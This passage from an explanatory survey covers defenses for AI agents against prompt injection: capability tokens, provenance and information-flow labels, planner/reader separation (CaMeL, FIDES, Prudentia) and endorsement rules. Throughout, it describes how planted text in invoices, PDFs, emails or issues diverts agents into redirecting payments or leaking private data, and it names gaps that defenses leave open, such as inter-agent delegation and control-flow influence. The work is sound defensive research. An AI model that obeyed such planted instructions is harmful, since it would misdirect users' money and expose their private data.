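The objection therefore holds for the token. It is weaker against AGENTCAP as a whole, because the check on sensitive arguments uses the user's instruction, which a stranger can't edit. But an allowlist engine could run the same check without issuing any tokens. The benchmark tests compare the complete system to having no defence, so they don't measure how much the tokens contributed. Tokens are more clearly useful when agents delegate work, or when a stolen token expires within seconds.

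### Conditions on the issuer

A token is more than ambient authority only if the issuer bases it on a choice made for the current task by someone entitled to make it. *CAPMAS* (2026) explains why narrowing a token's permissions isn't enough. It uses macaroons, tokens that each holder can restrict further without contacting the issuer. Macaroons stop an agent from gaining permissions through delegation, but they can't determine which permissions the user's request called for.

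The issuer should fix a task's limits before the agent reads any outsider's text. Otherwise, planted text could change both the agent's call and the limits on it, which is why Mellafe Zuvic bans model-written policies. CapScope avoids this by starting with a separate model call that receives only the user's request and the names of the project's files. Ordinary code turns that model's answer into an upper limit that no later text can raise, though a user may approve an addition. An attacker could still plant instructions in a file name, and the tests didn't cover this.

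Limits fixed in advance also need to be specific to each agent. Bouras and colleagues had a group of agents repair bugs in five small Python projects that contained planted instructions. The action they called for took effect in 47 of 75 runs without restrictions and in 33 of 75 under a policy tailored to the task in advance but shared by all the agents. With CapScope, which also gives each agent its own permissions, the number fell to 3 of 75.

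One agent has to edit the source code, so a policy shared by all the agents must let every agent edit it. CapScope gives the agents separate permissions, so the agent that runs the tests can't edit the code even if it reads planted text in their output. For source files, that agent meets the theorem's condition of holding no protected reference, although the group as a whole doesn't meet it.

With this protection, the average run took 316 seconds instead of 145, partly because agents kept retrying refused actions. The agents also completed 68 repairs instead of 72. All three successful attacks came through an instruction file that the coordinating agent loads automatically. Bouras and colleagues explain that planted text can still influence which permissions one agent requests for another, within the limits of the task. The test used one model and small projects, so the size of the improvement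 may not carry over to larger projects.

The issuer must also control which source can fill in each part of a grant. In *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026) describe a user who asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and open an issue in a named repository. Their system, IntentCap, lets the PDFs supply the contents of the tables but takes the repository's name only from the user. If hidden text in a PDF names another repository, IntentCap blocks the action because the user did not choose that repository.

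IntentCap accepted none of the 3,746 security-sensitive events when Zheng and colleagues replayed recorded events from several benchmarks. When they treated the user, the workflow instructions, the tool descriptions and the tool results as one trusted source, the system wrongly accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have refused (94%). The replays had no attacker who adapted and no agent that could try again, but they show that a carefully checked grant gives little protection if a document can choose the destination.

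Finally, the protection depends on how narrow the root capability is. In DelegateGuard's tests, none of 45 attacks succeeded when the root capability granted only the necessary permissions. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one outside web address to it for convenience, 30 of the 45 succeeded, although the gateway worked exactly as before.

A merchant can meet these conditions for a request such as "pay this supplier £400", because the request identifies the recipient and the amount. "Pay this month's invoices" identifies neither, so the issuer could take the account numbers from supplier records that the invoices' authors can't edit. If a supplier has no record yet, its account number exists only on the invoice, and someone has to confirm it before the issuer can grant permission to pay.

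## Tracking where an instruction or value came from

An account number from a stranger's document looks the same in a tool call as one from the merchant's records. A gateway could treat them differently if each value carried a provenance label, a record of the sources that influenced it. AGENTCAP's check on sensitive arguments does something similar by searching trusted sources for the value. A label does more because it stays with the value when software copies it, reformats it or combines it with others.

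### How provenance labels work

Rajani and colleagues add labels to their small programming language, using its ranking of memory cells' owners by trust. The labels follow these rules:

1. A value written in the program's own code starts with the highest label.
2. When the program reads a cell, the result's label drops to the rank of the cell's owner, unless it is already lower.
3. A value computed from several others takes the lowest of their labels.
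4. Before a write, the program compares the labels with the rank of the target cell's owner, and stops if they are too low.

Let L(v) be the label of the value, L(t) the label of the reference that picks out the target, and o the rank of the target's owner. The write goes ahead only if

min(L(v), L(t)) ≥ o.

The ordinary access check still applies. In the payout example, the stranger's account number keeps the stranger's label no matter how the agent reformats it. The payout setting belongs to the merchant, who ranks higher, so the change fails. If the merchant types the same number into a request, the number has the merchant's label and the change succeeds.

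### Copied values and control flow

The rules above track only copying and calculation. Rajani and colleagues prove that tracking these is enough to prevent confused deputy attacks under weaker assumptions than capabilities need. Outside endorsed commands, the deputy's code must still contain no write reference to a protected cell that the adversary wants to change. But the restriction on stored references now applies only to cells that the adversary can't write to. A reference stored in a cell the adversary can write to is harmless, because anything read from that cell gets a low label.

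The theorem still doesn't cover a useful payments agent, because the agent holds a protected reference. The check can nevertheless stop attacks on such an agent. In the paper's examples, it stops both the adversary who supplies a value and the one who exploits a stored reference, while capabilities don't guarantee protection against either.

Copy tracking misses the program that writes either 41 or 42, because both numbers come from the deputy's own code and so have the highest label. The same gap would let a stranger's text sway the agent towards the verified account that the merchant is about to close.

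To close the gap, the program also needs a label for its control flow, meaning the path it takes through the code. When it enters a branch, this label drops to that of the condition that led there, and it returns to its earlier level when the branch ends. If L(c) is the control-flow label, a write now requires

min(L(v), L(t), L(c)) ≥ o.

Rajani and colleagues prove that this version prevents every confused deputy attack in their model, apart from influence through endorsed commands, whatever the code or initial memory. It takes more work to run than copy tracking, and it stops two of the paper's five harmless programs. One copies a value from a less trusted cell to a more trusted one, and the other branches on a less trusted value. It stops them even though no adversary takes part, because the labels record only that the source is less trusted, not whether anyone has misused it.

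### Everything in the context may matter

Any text in a language model's context may influence any later output, including its choice of tool. The model has no separate branches or variables to label, so *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives each output the label of the least trusted text the model has received. *SPA* (2026) describes the same approach, in which a gateway checks each call against the combined label of everything the model has received.

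This is safe but very restrictive. After the agent reads one email from a stranger, it can't take a protected action for the rest of the conversation, even if the user asked for that action at the start. When Costa and colleagues added these checks to a basic GPT-4o agent on the AgentDojo benchmark, the share of banking tasks it completed without any attacks fell from 98.8% to 37.5%.

Some researchers try to estimate which text actually influenced an action. *GIF* (2026) scores the influence of earlier tokens on a proposed call, then shows the most influential passages to a language model that allows or denies the call. This should block fewer legitimate actions, but the deciding model may read the planted text.

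*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents NeuroTaint, which reconstructs these influences after a run. On the paper's own benchmark of 400 scenarios, NeuroTaint found 93.5% of the real flows from a source to an action, and 92.1% of the flows it reported were real. It could help an investigator, but it runs too late to stop a payment.

### A planner that never reads the document

In 2023, Willison proposed keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. Google DeepMind's CaMeL puts this idea into practice. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

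1. A planner model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program and keeps the tools' results in variables, whose contents the planner never sees.
3. If the program needs a fact from a document, the interpreter asks a reader model to extract it in a set format, such as an email address. The reader has no tools.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with the people who may read it. Values derived from it inherit those labels.
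5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the labels on the arguments.

CaMeL's designers call these labels capabilities, but they aren't references of Hardy's kind.

If the merchant asks for a summary of a document that contains the planted payout request, the request may mislead the reader, but the reader can't call a tool. The planner's program has no payout call, and nothing in the document can add one. But if the merchant asks the agent to update the payout account using a letter from the bank, the program does include the call, and a forged letter can supply the account number. Separating the models doesn't prevent this, so CaMeL also needs the label check.

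Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested the separation without any policies on the labels. They divided AgentDojo's tools among teams of agents and ran 949 attacked cases on each of five models. Attackers achieved their goals in 12.9% of cases on average without CaMeL and in 0.2% when every agent used it. Without CaMeL, the rate ranged from 36.1% for GPT-4.1 to zero for GPT-5.5. The attacks came from a fixed benchmark, so a zero doesn't show that a model would resist an attacker who adapts.

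All the remaining successful attacks happened when one agent passed work to another. The coordinating agent's planner never saw the planted text, but its program inserted that text into an instruction for a second agent, whose planner treated that text as a request from its user. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data through separate channels and keeping the labels attached to the data. No attack succeeded after that. Untrusted data could still determine which branch of a planned program ran, as in the program that writes 41 or 42.

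The separation makes agents less capable. On 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of professional work for teams of agents, CaMeL lowered completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the drop was 13.4 points. The fix for messages between agents lowered completion by another 3.2 points on average. A planner has to write code to handle results it hasn't seen, which may be why stronger models lose less.

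Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with its policies on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, using Claude Haiku 4.5. It completed 49. In 22 others the plan didn't accomplish what the user wanted, and in at least 17 the policies blocked it. They didn't run the tasks without the defense for comparison, so some of the failures may be due to the model. Their own system, CaMeLoT, checks the plan before any tool runs, which avoids starting a plan that would fail halfway through.

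The extra computation and delay are less certain. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, estimate in *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) that a second model roughly doubles the number of model calls, and that a task involving ten emails could take more than ten seconds. They based the delay estimate on published response times, not on a test of CaMeL.

### Labels at the gateway

Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, lets the planner choose each step as it goes. A policy engine acts as a gateway by checking the labels on every call before it runs, but the agent's own software has to track those labels. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES hides it in a variable. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without seeing its contents, ask a reader about it, or open it, which lowers the trust label of the planner's whole context.

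The engine applies two main rules. An agent may take a protected action only if the decision came from a trusted context, and some policies also require trusted arguments. Data may go only to people with permission to read it.

On AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic GPT-4o agent, counting attacker goals that it carried out. None succeeded once the policy checks were on, with or without hidden variables. With the variables but no checks, 21 succeeded. The checks therefore provided the security, and the variables recovered some of the lost work, as these completion rates without attacks show:

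| Tasks | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Travel is the exception because many of its tools are allowed to run after the agent reads untrusted text, so the basic agent lost nothing there. FIDES did worse because GPT-4o often handled the variables badly. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

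The zero depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a company can't know in advance which fields an attacker will choose. They also didn't measure the extra time and tokens the reader uses. *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (Microsoft, 2026) announced that FIDES was available in Microsoft's Agent Framework, so developers can now add these labels without building the system themselves.

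A gateway can also work with much less information. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) presents SAMOS, which labels tools instead of individual values. A developer or administrator marks whether each tool reads from confidential sources and whether it writes to confidential destinations. The gateway keeps one confidentiality level for the session and updates it after each call. SAMOS needs no changes to the planner.

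Ntousakis applied SAMOS to the attack on GitHub's MCP server that Invariant Labs demonstrated. Reading a public issue marks the session as public, and the gateway then blocks the attempt to read a private repository. This is the only case in the evaluation, which reports no attack success rate, completion rate or runtime overhead. The rule would also block an owner's request for the agent to consult private code about a public bug.

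Labelling whole tools causes problems even in this example, because the same GitHub tool reads both public and private files. Ntousakis suggests splitting the tool in two or having it report which kind of repository it read. The labels also record whether data is secret but not whether its source is trusted, so SAMOS cannot directly detect that a stranger supplied the account number in a payout request.

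### When the document is supposed to decide

Many legitimate tasks require an agent to act on the contents of a document. In some of AgentDojo's banking tasks, the user asks the agent to follow instructions in a file, for example to schedule a bill payment. Reading the file lowers the label of the context, so FIDES blocks the payment. The policy requires this block, but it prevents the agent from completing the user's task.

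The solution is endorsement, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes as treating selected data as trusted for a defined purpose. Rajani and colleagues used it for the compiler's billing command. A label shows only that text came from outside, so someone has to decide whether that text should steer a particular action.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which models agents' conversations as a small programming language, puts two limits on endorsement. Endorsing a value raises its trust level but doesn't make a secret public. An endorsement also has no effect if untrusted data led the program to that step, so an attacker can't use planted text to get that text endorsed.

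FIDES allows a limited form of endorsement without asking anyone. If the planner needs to know only whether an email requests a meeting, the reader can return a yes or no. A policy may accept that answer in a protected action because a single bit is too small to contain an instruction. The AgentDojo tests didn't use this feature. A single bit can still cause harm, since it is enough to choose between the merchant's two verified accounts.

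*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents Prudentia, which builds on FIDES to make better use of people's decisions. Prudentia's planner knows the policies and can ask the user to endorse a document before opening it. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls.

On AgentDojo with the o3-mini model, Prudentia completed 59.1% of tasks with no human help, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for a basic agent that asked before every consequential action. With o4-mini, it needed 19.2 human decisions across all the tasks it completed, while FIDES needed 36.8 and completed slightly more tasks. On WASP, a benchmark of simulated websites, planted text diverted an undefended agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the site and model, but never diverted Prudentia. Prudentia took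 about as many steps per task as the undefended agent and asked for no approvals. But the user's tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, so the agent never needed to open the untrusted text.

Kolluri and colleagues assumed that people would approve legitimate requests and stop malicious ones. That is optimistic, given how many dangerous commands the testers in Anthropic's study approved. Asking users less often may help, but each endorsement then covers more. If someone has planted an extra task in an email, a user who endorses the email also endorses that task.

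### An invoice with a new account number

Suppose the merchant asks the agent to pay an invoice from a new supplier, whose account number appears only on the invoice. The reader extracts the number, which gets an untrusted label. The policy requires a trusted recipient, so the gateway blocks the payment even though the merchant wants it.

If the merchant endorsed the whole invoice, as Prudentia allows, the planner would read all of it as trusted text, including any planted request to change the payout account, and the gateway would allow that call as well. Rajani and colleagues' endorsement instead switches off the label check for a whole command, so untrusted input can determine the target as well as the value.

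A safer endorsement would cover only the account number, and only for one payment up to an amount the merchant has agreed to. The rest of the invoice would stay hidden from the planner, and the payout setting would stay protected.

A system could treat the merchant's request to pay an invoice as permission to take the recipient's account number from that invoice and nowhere else. This would block payment to an account number planted in an unrelated email, but a forged invoice would still work because its account number comes from the document the merchant asked the agent to pay.

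Provenance can't distinguish an honest supplier's invoice from a forged one if both arrive by the same route with the same label. The merchant still has to confirm the account by some other route. The merchant can then add the account to the supplier's record under the merchant's own label, and later payments can use the account from that record.

That record is useful only if every change to it requires the same confirmation. Otherwise it has the same weakness as the verified list that an agent updated from invoices every night. The label has to stay with the number in storage, as it does when one agent passes data to another.

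### Private text in a public comment

Trust labels don't prevent leaks. When planted text leads the agent to post the customer list as a comment on a page that anyone may edit, the labels allow the write even though it is based on the least trusted input. The formal definition of a confused deputy attack doesn't cover this leak for much the same reason.

The gateway needs another label that records who may read each value. If z is derived from x and y, only people who may read both may read z:

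readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

The agent may send z to a group of recipients only if all of them are in readers(z). Only the merchant's staff may read the customer list, but anyone can read the comment, so the gateway blocks the comment. It doesn't have to recognise the list in the comment's text, because anything the model writes after reading the list inherits the restriction, even if the model has summarised, translated or encoded the names. The same rule would have blocked the GitLost comment that contained the private file.

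Sometimes the merchant wants to publish something private. Costa and colleagues describe a policy that permits this if the decision to send came from a trusted context. The gateway would then let the agent post a private price list at the merchant's request. If the agent had opened a stranger's text first, the gateway would apply the readers rule and block the post.

This doesn't help the company that wants an agent to answer public bug reports from its private code. The question comes from a stranger and the answer draws on a private file, so the gateway would block even a harmless reply. To let the reply through, someone has to permit that specific disclosure, which researchers call declassification. Kolluri and colleagues left declassification out of Prudentia because whether to reveal something depends heavily on the situation, and they preferred to have a person approve each message.

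For a narrow question, the company could restrict the form of the answer. If the question is which version will fix a bug, the reader could pick from a list of 16 versions, and a policy could allow that type of value to become public. Each answer would then reveal at most four bits. An attacker who asks many questions can collect more, so the company would also need to limit the number of answers. Even then, Costa and colleagues' guarantee covers only the data that the agent sends. Someone who can observe which tools the agent calls may still learn something from the order of the calls.
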